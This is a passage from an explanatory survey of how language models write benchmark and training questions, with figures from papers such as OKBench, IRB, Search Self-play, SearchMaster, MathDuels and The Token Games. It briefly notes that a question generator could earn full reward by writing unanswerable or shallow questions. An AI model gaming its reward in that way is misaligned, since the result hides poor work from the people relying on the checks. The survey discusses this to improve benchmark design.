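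Li and colleagues also tested whether the topics were hard in themselves or only when GPT-4 wrote the questions. They had people with access to Wikipedia write questions on the same topics. (The writer was one of the authors according to the preprint and crowdworkers according to the published version, but the results are identical.) Averaged over history, economics and science, the difficulty of these questions was 0.22, compared with 0.41 for AutoBencher's and 0.19 for MMLU. The unexpected rankings partly held up, which supports the claim that the search finds real gaps in models' knowledge. But most of the extra difficulty seems to come from the way GPT-4 writes questions, and a question can be hard for reasons unrelated to what a model knows.

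Crowdworkers compared each factual answer with the Wikipedia text it came from, and computer science PhD students checked the mathematics. They found faulty answers in about 5% of the items, from 3% in mathematics to 7% in history. The overall rate is close to that of many human-written tests. However, comparing an answer with its source cannot show whether other answers are equally good.

### What makes a question fair

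A question written from a document should make sense to somebody who has never seen the document, have one right answer, and ask about something worth knowing. Suppose that the generator receives this invented article:

> In 1887, cholera killed 212 people in the port of Marrowby. Edith Sorrel, the town physician, traced the outbreak to a public pump on Quay Street. The council reopened the fish market nine days after the last death.

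It writes two questions:

- Which physician traced the 1887 cholera outbreak in Marrowby to a public pump? (Edith Sorrel)
- What did the council do after the outbreak? (It reopened the fish market.)

The question about the physician meets all the requirements. It gives the place, year and event, and only one person fits. Anyone who has studied the outbreak would expect to know her name, so a test taker that gets it wrong lacks a piece of knowledge.

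The question about the council meets none of these criteria. A test taker without the article cannot tell which council or which outbreak it refers to. Even if it could, the council presumably did many things afterwards, so a model that answered "It closed the pump" might be right and still be marked wrong. The generator could fix both faults by asking how many days after the last death of the 1887 outbreak the Marrowby council reopened the fish market. That question makes sense without the article and has one answer, nine, but hardly anyone would care whether a model knew it.

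AutoBencher's sample items have similar problems. Using articles related to secret societies, the generator wrote a question about who was assassinated in 1963. The keyed answer is John F. Kennedy, but the civil rights leader Medgar Evers was also assassinated that year. Another question requires the test taker to name the university of a historian who offered a three-part definition of secret societies. The search uses view counts to help avoid obscure topics, but popular articles still contain plenty of trivia. Crowdworkers put 12% of AutoBencher's economics questions in the highest category of importance, compared with 3% of MMLU's, but they also judged 10% to have no importance, compared with 2% of MMLU's.

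Automatic checks catch some of these faults. In *YourBench* (2025), a system that turns a user's documents into a test, the generator must quote the passage that supports each answer, and a program confirms that the quotation closely matches the source. The check takes little computation and catches invented evidence, but both Marrowby questions would pass it. After filtering, human reviewers judged about 85% of the questions valid. The reviewers could see the source text, so they could still accept a question that made no sense without it. The results also show a trade-off in choosing a generator. Reviewers accepted 96% of the questions from o3 mini, a small reasoning model, but those questions covered a narrow range.

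*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a system that writes a test from each day's news, uses a second pass in which a model rejects any question that mentions "the article", leaves the date unclear, or refers to people and events without naming them. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) goes further and has GPT-5.1 answer each question again from the articles, then compare the question with a reworded set of rules. A human reviewer still rejected about 15% of the items that had passed these checks, and an independent researcher rejected 19% of a sample of 100. A builder who relies on automatic checks alone should probably expect a similar share of bad items.

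### Documents newer than the training data

A test taker may have memorised much of a Wikipedia article that has been online for years. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 therefore use documents that appeared after the test takers finished training. This prevents contamination and reduces overlap, since neither model can have learned the new facts.

Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, started from 2,000 Wikipedia articles from 2024 and 2025. Their system selects sentences that human editors supported with citations. GPT-4.1 mini rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense alone and checks that the cited web page supports it. The model then breaks the fact into linked parts, such as a person, a job and a team. A program hides one part, and the model writes a question whose answer is the hidden part. Joining two facts produces a question that takes two steps to answer. Writing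 1,838 questions cost about $18, and reviewers found no fault in 94.5% of a sample of 200.

*LiveSearchBench* (2025) describes a way to identify new facts without relying on a model's judgement. A program compares two dated copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and keeps only the entries added or changed between them. It builds questions from these entries and runs a database query to confirm that each question has exactly one answer. The query guards against ambiguity better than a model's opinion does, but it can only rule out other answers that are in Wikidata.

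Researchers can score the same model twice, once closed-book and once open-book. In OKBench, the open-book test taker received the article used to write the question. In IRB and LiveSearchBench, it received whatever documents a search returned.

| Test | Test taker | Closed-book | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OKBench, multiple choice | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 96.6% |
| OKBench, multiple choice | Gemma 3 4B | 44.2% | 94.1% |
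| OKBench, open-ended | GPT-4o | 17.7% | 91.8% |
| OKBench, open-ended | Gemma 3 4B | 10.5% | 86.1% |
| IRB, one-step questions | GPT-5 | 39.4% | 83.5% |
| IRB, one-step questions | GPT-4.1 mini | 11.1% | 80.6% |
| IRB, one-step questions | Llama 4 Scout | 7.7% | 73.5% |
| LiveSearchBench, 2025 facts | Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| LiveSearchBench, 2025 facts | Qwen2.5 3B | 2.8% | 16.1% |

GPT-4.1 mini wrote the IRB questions, but without documents it could answer only 11.1% of the one-step questions. With documents, this small, cheap model wrote questions that GPT-5, a much stronger model, mostly answered incorrectly. Li's conclusion that models cannot write factual questions beyond their own knowledge therefore applies only to models working from memory.

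The closed-book scores are higher than one might expect for facts the models cannot have seen, partly because of the question format. On OKBench, GPT-4o scored 60% when it could choose from four options and 18% when it had to produce the answer, so a builder who wants to measure recall should avoid multiple choice. The difference in format also affects AutoBencher's comparison with MMLU, because AutoBencher's questions are open-ended and MMLU's are multiple choice.

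New articles also contain old facts. One OKBench question, written from March 2025 news, asks when the boxer George Foreman was born. Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of OKBench questions clear, but only 66% both clear and new. Li, Xu and colleagues give more weight to clarity because reviewers often disagreed about what counted as new. LiveSearchBench largely avoids this problem. Without documents, Llama 3.2 3B scored 17.0% on questions about facts added to Wikidata in late 2021, which could have been in its training data, and 3.3% on questions about facts added in mid-2025.

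A test built from recent news needs new questions as developers train new models. News from March 2025 was new to GPT-4o but may be familiar to a model released this year. A daily OKBench test costs about $4. A LiveNewsBench release, whose questions draw on several articles about the same event, costs about $700, and updates are planned every quarter.

It is less clear whether tests written from documents rank models in the same order as human-written ones. *YourBench* gives a partial answer. Its system wrote new multiple-choice questions from a few Wikipedia articles on each of seven MMLU subjects. The models' average scores put them in exactly the same order on the new test as on MMLU. The match was much looser for scores on individual subjects, where the correlation over all 56 pairs of old and new scores was only 0.30 or 0.38, depending on the measure. The comparison involved at most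 eight models, so the identical ranking is weak evidence that the method could separate two closely matched models.

### When the test taker gets the same tools

Most deployed assistants can now search the web and run code. Giving the test taker the same help as the generator removes much of the difficulty and many of the differences between models. On OKBench's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o led Gemma 3 4B by 16 points without the article and by less than three with it. On IRB's one-step questions, retrieval shrank the gap between GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout from 32 points to 10. Once a model has the right document, the test mainly measures reading, which all but the smallest models do well. Gemma 3 1B scored only 59% on OKBench even with the article.

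Code would have a similar effect on AutoBencher's mathematics questions, since a test taker with Python could compute the sample items as easily as the generator did. Extra tools matter less for problems that are hard to set up or understand. Zhang and colleagues note that web search raised GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, only from 24.8% to 30.7%.

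Search also helps less than having the right document. The generator for LiveNewsBench starts with a group of articles about one event, while the test taker has to find them, usually with a limit of five searches and five page visits. Scores ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model, the search software and the number of searches allowed. On LiveSearchBench, the two small models in the table scored 26.7% and 36.3% with retrieval on 2021 facts, and much lower on 2025 facts. A builder can therefore give both the generator and the test taker search and still have a useful test, but it will measure the ability to find information as well as remember it.

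Closed-book scores are still useful for interpreting open-book scores. Zhang and colleagues cite a model that answered 62.5% of SimpleQA's factual questions without internet access. If such a model scored 90% with search, search would not deserve credit for the whole 90%. On a test of new facts, the closed-book score should be close to what guessing would produce, and a higher score indicates that some questions are old or easy to guess. OKBench prompts its generator for questions that a model can answer only with the article, so a low closed-book score is a sign that the design worked. Li and colleagues wanted AutoBencher to measure what the test taker knew, so they required questions to be answerable without the article, and a low closed-book score there is a finding about the test taker.

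Stored knowledge may also help when search fails. Do and colleagues looked at IRB questions for which the search had missed at least one relevant document. GPT-5, which had the best closed-book score, answered 55% of them correctly, and Llama 3.3 70B answered 30% correctly. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini both scored 38%, although GPT-4.1's closed-book score was more than twice GPT-4.1 mini's. Closed-book scores are therefore only a rough guide to how well a model performs with poor search results.

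Sometimes the builder needs to measure stored knowledge. *ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to memorise a catalogue of about 47,000 software tools, so that they could choose a tool without looking it up. The generator read each tool's description and wrote questions about it, while the test taker saw only the label it had learned for the tool. On a standard test, the models included a correct tool among their first 50 suggestions for more than 90% of the requests, but some of them scored close to chance on the factual questions. So they had learned to match requests to labels without retaining much about what the tools did, a problem that would have been hidden if they had been allowed to read the descriptions.

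Running a test with and without the source document also helps find bad items. If several capable models miss a question even with the document, the wording or the answer key is probably at fault. If they miss it without the document but get it right with it, they lacked the fact. This check would suit AutoBencher's economics test, where the best model failed 32% of the questions. Giving the test takers the Wikipedia articles would show how many of those failures came from missing knowledge and how many from faulty keys like the one about the fish market.

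## Search agents that build a question backwards from its answer

A document gives the generator little advantage over a test taker that can also search. The generator can gain a larger advantage by working as a search agent, a model that runs a search, reads the results and decides what to look up next. It starts from the answer, follows links away from it, notes a clue at each step, and writes a question that leads back along the same route. The test taker has the same search engine but starts with only the clues.

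### Why the direction matters

In an invented example, the builder gives the generator the answer "Harrow Bridge". The generator runs three searches:

1. The page on Harrow Bridge, the longest wooden bridge in Norland, names its designer, the engineer Ines Calder.
2. Calder's page mentions that she shared the 1924 Orme Medal with a chemist, Tomas Reik.
3. Reik's page gives his birthplace, the town of Aldmoor.

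The generator then hides the names and writes, "A chemist born in Aldmoor shared the 1924 Orme Medal with an engineer. That engineer designed the longest wooden bridge in Norland. What is the bridge called?"

The generator could follow any link at each step, and could have tried another page if Reik's had been empty. The test taker has to find one particular person. Aldmoor may have produced a dozen chemists, and the search results for the town may not mention any of them.

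This advantage comes from the record of the search, which the model does not keep. If a fresh copy of the generator takes the test, it sees only the question and has to search like any other model. It may still benefit from knowing more about the subjects the generator tends to choose.

*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) provides direct evidence that a model can write questions it cannot answer, even with tools. The pipeline picks an entity such as a mountain from Wikidata, and a program computes the answer from the entity's recorded figures. A model, gpt-oss-120b, then writes clues that describe the entity without naming it. The same model attempts each question, first closed-book and then with a browser, Python and specialist tools, and the pipeline discards the questions it answers too often. Human reviewers judged 268 of the 354 remaining questions valid. Because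 the pipeline selects for questions the model struggles to answer, the result shows that the question writer can have an advantage over the test taker, but not how often it does.

Longer chains are hard for large models as well. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a pipeline that builds chains of up to ten links and writes questions that run through them in reverse. Two large open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.6, answered 39% and 43% of the questions correctly. Some failures may be due to faulty questions, since the report describes only automatic checks.

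### How Search Self-play writes a question

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the backward method in detail. The system, like most of those discussed below, makes questions for training, not testing. One model writes the questions, as the generator, and tries to answer them, as the solver. It searches the same copy of Wikipedia in both roles.

1. The program draws an answer from a list of 50,000, taken from public training sets, and specifies how many searches the question should require.
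2. The generator thinks of something associated with the answer and searches for a fact that connects the two.
3. This "preceding fact" becomes the new target, and the generator looks for another fact that leads to it. It repeats this until the chain is long enough.
4. The last fact it finds becomes the opening clue, and the generator writes the question.
5. The program discards questions that are empty, very short, contain the answer, or were written without any search.
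6. A model tries to answer from the documents that the generator's searches returned, with four unrelated documents mixed in. It cannot search. If it gets the answer wrong, the program discards the question.
7. The solver attempts each remaining question five times, with up to ten searches per attempt. The generator's reward is 1 minus the share of correct attempts.

Without the document check in step 6, the generator could earn the full reward in step 7 by writing questions that have no answer.

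In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the answer is Castle Drogo, a country house in Devon. The generator moved from the castle to its architect, Edwin Lutyens, then to the garden designer Gertrude Jekyll, and then to Hestercombe House, where the two had worked together. It then asked which 20th-century castle in Devon was designed by the architect who created the Hestercombe garden with Jekyll. The program had specified three searches, but the solver needed only two. A model with broad knowledge might need none, because "20th-century castle in Devon" nearly identifies Castle Drogo, the last castle built in England.

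Training on these questions raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 41.5 to 49.5 on seven existing question sets. A 32-billion-parameter version rose from 55.1 to 58.5. Lu and colleagues also trained the small model without the document check, and with versions of the check that included different numbers of unrelated documents. The first row below averages the scores they list for the untrained model.

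| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Trained without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check, one unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check, four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check, seven unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Training achieved almost nothing without the check. On general questions, every version of the check raised scores by at least eight points. The evidence on multi-step questions is weaker, because the scores go up and down with no clear pattern, and the result with four documents may partly reflect luck.

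The unrelated documents are meant to stop the generator from writing questions whose answer depends on which documents the solver has been given. A generator that has read five biographies can ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which a model can answer only if it is given those five biographies and no others. In another case the generator started from Otis Williams, a member of the Motown group the Temptations, and wrote just "Temptations singer". The documents it had collected were mostly about Williams, so a model reading them would give the expected answer, but a solver searching on its own answered David Ruffin, who also sang with the group.

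The share of questions that passed the checks rose from near zero to about half by the end of training. When Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the system in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, only 8.3% of early questions passed the document check. They attribute this to giving the generator only the answer, with no information about how it relates to anything else. Their version supplies a path of linked facts from Wikidata, and more of the early questions passed. These were small models, and a current leading model would probably produce fewer unusable questions.

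How hard the questions were also depended on continuing to train the generator. When Lu and colleagues trained only the solver and left the generator unchanged, the solver soon answered about 90% of the questions, so starting from the answer does not guarantee a hard question.

### Chains that are shorter than they look

A generator can read several pages and still write a question that needs only one of them. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Dr. Free* when they reproduced Dr. Zero, an earlier system whose generator starts from a passage and is supposed to search for more. With one small model as the generator, nearly all the questions labelled as multi-step came from runs with no search. With a slightly stronger model, 85% did. In both cases, the starting passage usually contained the answer.

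Rewarding the generator when the solver fails does not prevent this, because a solver can also fail a one-step question. *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) made three changes relevant to this problem.

The first is an explicit evidence chain. The generator starts from a document instead of a given answer, writes down each linked fact as it finds it, and then has to write a question that needs the whole chain. Tan and colleagues had a separate model, GLM-5, classify 10,000 questions from each version of the generator:

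| Generator | Needs several documents | Needs only one lookup | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary prompt | 24.2% | 47.1% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, evidence chain | 45.6% | 38.6% | 15.8% |
| After SearchMaster training, evidence chain | 78.6% | 15.0% | 6.4% |

The new prompt alone nearly doubled the share of genuine multi-step questions, and a test builder could adopt it without training anything.

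The second change is a frozen verifier, a copy of the original model that judges questions and answers and is not updated during training. Its standard therefore cannot loosen as the generator and solver change. But the verifier started with the same knowledge as both of them, so it may accept a mistake that all three share.

Finally, Tan and colleagues tied the generator's reward to search depth. The solver attempts each question eight times. If it succeeds on some attempts but not all, the program finds h, the smallest number of different searches in any successful attempt, and the reward before any penalty is

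0.2 + 0.8 × min(h / 10, 1)

Suppose three attempts succeed, after two, seven and nine searches. Then h is 2 and the reward is 0.36, because the two-search attempt shows that a short route exists. If the shortest successful attempt had taken eight searches, the reward would have been 0.84. When Tan and colleagues rewarded questions by success rate instead, h settled at two or three as the solver improved, whereas with the depth reward it stayed between eight and ten. A vague question also takes many searches, so a high h does not prove that a question is good.

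The full system, which also penalises agents for opening too many documents, raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, from 30% to 60%. A simpler version with the same filters reached 45%.

Qian and colleagues measure shortcuts more directly. Their reward compares how probable a model finds the correct answer, A, to question q in different situations:

gain = ℓ(A | q, all passages) − max ℓ(A | q, shortcut)

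Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The shortcuts give the model no documents, only the starting passage, the results of one search, or any single passage from the chain. The generator gets this reward only if the full set of passages makes the answer more probable than every shortcut does. In the bridge example, the model would score "Harrow Bridge" with all three pages and then with each page alone. If the bridge's own page were enough, the gain would be about zero.

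### Questions that a model can answer from memory

The Harrow Bridge question has this fault. A model may have learned in training which wooden bridge is the longest in Norland, in which case it can answer without using the details about the chemist, the medal and the engineer. For that model, the question tests recall of one fact rather than searching. The document check doesn't catch this problem and even favours such questions, because a model that can already recall the answer will pass the check whatever the documents contain. Lu and colleagues' prompt forbids questions that general knowledge can answer, but neither their rule checks nor their document check tests for them.

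Several later pipelines do run a closed-book check. Tan and colleagues reject any question that the verifier can answer without tools. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dropping questions that a model could answer without search. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open models, sets a stricter rule, under which a strong model must fail all eight closed-book attempts and an agent with search must succeed in at least one of eight.

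Repeating the attempt matters because recall is unreliable. If a model recalls an answer one time in ten, the question has a 90% chance of surviving a single attempt but only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of surviving eight.

Few figures exist for how many questions this check removes. The closest come from Qian and colleagues, who took 100 multi-step questions from each of three generators and had a judge test each one for shortcuts without seeing the answer key.

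| Generator | Answerable from memory | Answerable from the starting passage | Answerable after one search | Left after a closed-book check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 17% | 81% | 65% | 83% |
| Wikidata chains, rewarded for solver failures | 48% | 20% | 45% | 52% |
| Dr. Free | 5% | 3% | 2% | 95% |

The last column shows what would remain if a builder discarded every question counted in the first. With only 100 questions per generator, the true rate for Dr. Free could be from about 2% to 11%. The audit also tested for the same shortcuts that Dr. Free's reward penalises, so other shortcuts may remain. Nearly half the questions built from Wikidata chains needed no search, even though each had a real chain of facts behind it. A closed-book check would leave 83% of Dr. Zero's questions, most of them answerable from one passage, so the builder also needs to check whether a single passage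 is enough to answer each question.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a similar problem. It includes a set of search questions made by automatically turning Wikipedia facts about obscure subjects into multi-step questions. Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. A closed-book filter using the same models would have removed nearly a third of the set.

The result of a closed-book check depends on which model takes it. A question that the 9-billion-parameter verifier in SearchMaster cannot answer may be easy for a much larger test taker. Lee and colleagues ran their closed-book and tool checks again with Llama 4 Maverick in place of gpt-oss-120b. Of the 113 questions that had passed the original checks, the new checks removed 24, or 21%. A builder should therefore run the closed-book check with the strongest available models from several developers, and repeat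 it when new models come out.

Questions that take more steps to answer also tend to reveal more of the solution. *RARE* (2026), which describes a method for building tests of document search, reports that 63–81% of generated one-step questions revealed none of the answer, depending on the subject, compared with 52–69% of four-step questions. The longer questions more often included an intermediate step or part of the answer.

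### Second answers that the generator missed

The builder could fix the Harrow Bridge question by deleting "the longest wooden one in Norland", so that it ends with "Which wooden bridge did that engineer design?" A model could no longer answer from the last clue alone, but the question would have a second correct answer, because Calder also designed a small wooden footbridge at Fenwick. The generator missed the footbridge because it started from the page on Harrow Bridge and had no reason to look for a list of Calder's works. The answer key would therefore mark a test taker wrong for following all the clues and correctly answering "Fenwick Bridge".

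Building a question backwards makes this fault likely. The generator confirms that Harrow Bridge leads to Calder, but the question depends on Calder leading only to Harrow Bridge. The document check also misses the fault, because none of the collected pages mentions Fenwick.

In Lee and colleagues' test, human reviewers found that 24 of the 354 questions (7%) had clues that were ambiguous or fitted more than one entity, even though the pipeline had already filtered for ambiguity.

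*Glasseek* (2026), which describes training and testing search agents, uses a verifier agent to search for a different entity that also satisfies the question. *Beam Model Technical Report* instead collects common wrong answers from several attempts at each question, without a special search. A model then compares each wrong answer with the answer key, and the question is discarded if both answers fit it. For the bridge question, the attempts would probably include "Fenwick Bridge".

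Adding a clue can restore a single answer, but the clue must not identify the answer by itself. *K2-Horizon* describes adding details that are each true of the intended answer and none of its rivals, but also of many other things. For Harrow Bridge, "opened in the 1930s" would work if Fenwick opened earlier. Many bridges opened in the 1930s, so the detail barely helps anyone who has not found Calder.

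### Using these checks in a test

A faulty question adds only a little noise to training, because the system will make thousands more, but in a test it changes somebody's score. The document check, the closed-book check, the search for rival answers and the comparison with single passages all carry over to tests, because each examines whether the question works as intended. The rewards carry over less well. *Self-Play Meets Skill Evolution* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the generator most when the solver succeeds on half its attempts, and penalises questions that the solver always or never answers correctly. This suits a model that is learning, but it would tune a test to one solver.

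Lu and colleagues' list of answers would also be a poor choice for a test. It comes from public question sets that many models have probably trained on, so the generator and the test taker are likely to share knowledge of the answers.

Both models should also search the same collection of pages. Some questions in the pipeline from *Beam Model Technical Report* relied on pages missing from the search provider's index, and a test taker cannot find those pages however well it searches.

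Even after these checks, a test's difficulty may come from something other than the chain. On Lee and colleagues' 268 valid questions, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the hidden entity 86% of the time but gave the correct final answer only 20% of the time. Most failures across the six test takers came from using an inexact figure, such as an approximate population, when the answer key required the recorded one. The score therefore measures the ability to find exact figures more than the ability to follow clues.

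Building questions this way takes many model calls. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) describes training questions built by expanding backward from Wikidata. It reports about 17.5 calls for each question kept, although none of the questions needed more than three steps. Research tasks take more work. For the benchmark in *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026), turning a simple question into a full research task took an average of 265 tool calls, and three researchers then spent 182 hours reviewing a sample of 100 tasks.

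## Writing reasoning problems that the author cannot solve

Documents and search give a generator information that the test taker lacks. In the AutoBencher paper, Li and colleagues argue that a generator needs some such advantage, because otherwise its own ability limits how difficult its questions can be. Their argument is convincing for questions of fact, which nobody can answer by reasoning.

An author can sometimes get the answer key to a reasoning problem without solving it. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from their product can take years, so an author who starts with the primes can set a problem they could not solve from the product alone. A model might also write a good new problem by changing a condition in an old one, and leave someone else to solve it.

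Any model can write an unsolvable problem, such as one with contradictory conditions. Evidence against Li and colleagues' claim therefore has to show both that the model failed to solve its own problem and that the problem has a solution.

### Problems that their authors got wrong

In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had models write programming contest problems by changing the conditions of random problems from Codeforces, a contest website. For each new problem, the model also wrote two programs meant to solve it. One was fast enough to count as a proper solution, and the other was slow and simple, and so unlikely to be wrong. The system ran both on a large set of inputs and kept the problem only if their outputs agreed. This check raised the share of correct solutions from 86% to 94%.

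The model failed to solve about 4.2% of the problems even though they were solvable. The automatic check could not have identified these problems, because it discards a problem whenever the fast program is wrong, even if the problem is sound. Zhou and colleagues relied on expert competitive programmers, who recorded whether each problem had a solution within the time and memory limits and, separately, whether the model's approach was correct. The 4.2% are apparently the problems that the experts judged solvable but the model got wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe this checking as extremely labour-intensive and leave an automatic substitute to future work.

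The published example shows how a model can write a problem it cannot solve. In the original problem, two rival restaurant chains want to open as many restaurants as possible at the junctions of a road network that has no loops, and neighbouring junctions may not host different chains. The model added a rule that junctions two steps apart may not host the same chain. The new rule takes one sentence to state, but with it the method that solved the original problem no longer works, and the model did not find a working replacement.

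The example also contains a mistake. The problem statement gives three as the maximum number of restaurants for five junctions in a row, but four fit if one chain takes the first two junctions, the other takes the last two, and the middle one stays empty. The rules still define a proper problem, but the printed sample would mislead a test taker that relied on it, so a builder would have to correct the sample before using the problem.

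The new problems were on average 334 points harder than the originals on Codeforces' difficulty scale. According to Zhou and colleagues, however, the models mostly combined known algorithms and seldom wrote a problem that needed a new idea. For a test taker that learned the same algorithms, the difficulty therefore lies in combining them.

A model can also write a problem that it fails but other models find easy. In the *MathDuels* contest (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), models write mathematics problems for one another. Kimi K2.5 asked how many subsets of the numbers from 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Its answer key gave 199, but 16 models found the correct answer, 98. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a wrong key for a problem in functional analysis that 15 of 17 other models solved. These are counterexamples to the strictest version of the claim, but they are of little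 use to someone who wants to build a harder test.

Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026), in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, had a model write problems that target its own weaknesses. They collected problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, that Llama 3.3 70B got wrong in all five attempts. Another model proposed which weak skills explained the failures, and Llama then wrote new problems that needed those skills. Three stronger models supplied the answer keys, which the researchers also checked by hand.

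Across ten sets of new problems, Llama solved 78.5%, compared with 77% of MATH, so the new problems were on average no harder for it than MATH. It solved only 45% of the hardest set, but that set had just 20 problems. Fu and colleagues also found that Llama wrote more flawed problems on the topics where it was weakest. A generator working beyond its ability may therefore run short of valid problems before it runs short of hard ones.

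### How difficult the problems are

Xu and colleagues had 19 models write 30 problems each, 570 in total, spread evenly over six areas of mathematics. The process has five steps:

1. The author writes a prompt for itself about how to make a hard problem in the given area.
2. It follows that prompt and writes a problem with an answer.
3. It rewrites the problem to demand deeper reasoning, sometimes more than once.
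4. Every other model attempts the problem, and a program compares the answers with the key.
5. If any answer differs from the key, GPT-5.4 reviews the problem, the key and the competing answers. It either rejects the problem as badly posed or chooses the correct answer, which replaces the key if the author was wrong.

The last step allows a problem to count even if its author could not solve it. But GPT-5.4 chooses among answers the models have already given, so at least one of them must have found the right one. The limit is therefore the ability of the whole group rather than that of the author. GPT-5.4 rejected 11 problems, which left 559.

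Xu and colleagues then fitted a Rasch model, a standard method in educational testing that estimates the ability of the solvers and the difficulty of the problems together. With S as a solver's rating and D as a problem's difficulty on the same scale, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − S) / 400))

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest author, and its problems had an average difficulty of 1624. Grok 4.1 Fast had a solver rating of 1500. On a problem of that difficulty, D − S is 124 and 10^(124/400) is about 2.04, so Grok's chance of solving it is 1/3.04, or 33%. GPT-5.4, the strongest solver with a rating of 2268, would have a 98% chance on the same problem.

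About 39% of the valid problems were too easy to distinguish between solvers, because every model other than the author solved them. Xu and colleagues had told the models to write hard problems, so many of the models evidently could not tell what other models would find hard, or could not write such problems.

The models' ranking as solvers only partly matches their ranking as authors, so an author's ability does not by itself determine how hard its problems are. Grok 4.20 was the seventh-best of the 19 solvers but the worst author. Gemini 3 Flash with little time to reason was the weakest solver but the eighth-best author. With more time, it was the fourth-best author, so the model may have knowledge of what makes a problem hard even when it has too little time to work through one. Each author's rating is based on only 30 problems, so places in the middle of the table are uncertain.

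Stronger models tended to write harder problems. Xu and colleagues report that 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest and strongest models were too hard for at least one of the previous three best solvers, compared with 8.0% of the other models' problems. However, they also report that these two models wrote 275 problems, which does not fit a design in which each model wrote 30.

Solvers' error rate depended heavily on how the authors were prompted. When the four strongest authors wrote a problem in a single step, solvers got 5.1% of the answers wrong. Having the authors first write their own prompts raised this to 9.5%, and having them also rewrite the problems raised it to 25.0%. The same models wrote the problems each time, so a simple prompt had left much of their ability unused. Some of the extra errors may come from faulty problems, since rewriting a problem gives the author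 more chances to introduce a mistake.

Code made less difference. When solvers could run code, their error rate on the hardest version fell from 25.0% to 21.1%, or 91 errors in 432 attempts. When the authors could run code too, solvers made 84 errors. Xu and colleagues list this as 21.8%, but 84 of 432 is 19.4%. By either figure, code gave the authors no clear advantage. Their conclusion that tools do not help an author make problems harder may be too strong, because an author could use code to construct a problem around an answer it has already chosen, and the experiment does not show how often the authors tried this.

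### Choosing the solution first

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) sets up duels that reward this approach. The author writes a short Python function that accepts some inputs and rejects others, and must supply an input that the function accepts. The solver sees only the function. Suppose an author multiplies the primes 8,191 and 10,007 to get 81,967,337, then writes a function that accepts any factor of this product greater than 1 and smaller than the product itself. The author doesn't have to factor the product to know that 8,191 works. GPT-5.4 wrote a puzzle like this around a 39-digit prime, and Grok 4.20 failed to find a factor.

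A program runs the function on both models' inputs. If the author's solution fails, the solver wins the round. If both solutions work, the round is a draw. If only the author's works, the author wins. Eighteen models wrote 12,852 puzzles for one another. Opponents solved 55.6% of them, and 28.2% were invalid because the author's solution was wrong. Authors won with the remaining 16.3%.

After the duels, Henniger and Poesia gave each model its own valid puzzles again, without the notes it had made while writing them. The table lists eight of the models.

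| Model | Opponents' valid puzzles solved | Rounds won as author | Own solution wrong | Own valid puzzles solved again without notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 60.4% | 6.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 38.2% | 9.7% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 33.8% | 10.5% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.2% | 28.7% | 3.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.5% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.9% | 11.6% | 51.8% | 86.3% |
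| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.8% | 0.1% | 74.8% | 90.0% |
| All 18 models | 77.4% | 16.3% | 28.2% | 90.0% |

The last column is the most direct evidence against the claim that a generator's ability limits the difficulty of its questions. Models failed about one in ten of their own valid puzzles, even though a program had confirmed that each had a solution. GPT-5.4 failed 17% of its own puzzles but about 1% of other models' puzzles. Models would probably solve some of the failed puzzles on a second or third attempt, so the figures overstate how many were beyond their ability. But they show that knowing the solution in advance can give an author a large advantage over a fresh copy of itself.

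A puzzle can have a known solution that nobody can reach by reasoning. An author can choose a secret word and write a function that accepts only inputs whose hash (a scrambled code computed from the text) matches the word's. The author knows the word, but a solver may have to guess it. Three other models attempted the valid puzzles and solved 45% of those about cryptography, but 94% of those about manipulating digits. The strongest authors tended to write puzzles based on hashes and ciphers. For about 15% of GPT-5.4's valid puzzles, both its opponent and GPT-5.4 itself, on the second run, failed to find a solution. Henniger and Poesia think that such puzzles are genuinely difficult, but puzzles that depend on an unguessable password would produce the same result.

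A puzzle may also have a simpler solution than the intended one. DeepSeek V3.2 built a puzzle on the mathematics of encryption and gave a 12-digit number as its solution. GPT-5.5 found that the number 1 also worked. This is a legitimate win in a duel, but in a test it means that the question measures something simpler than intended.

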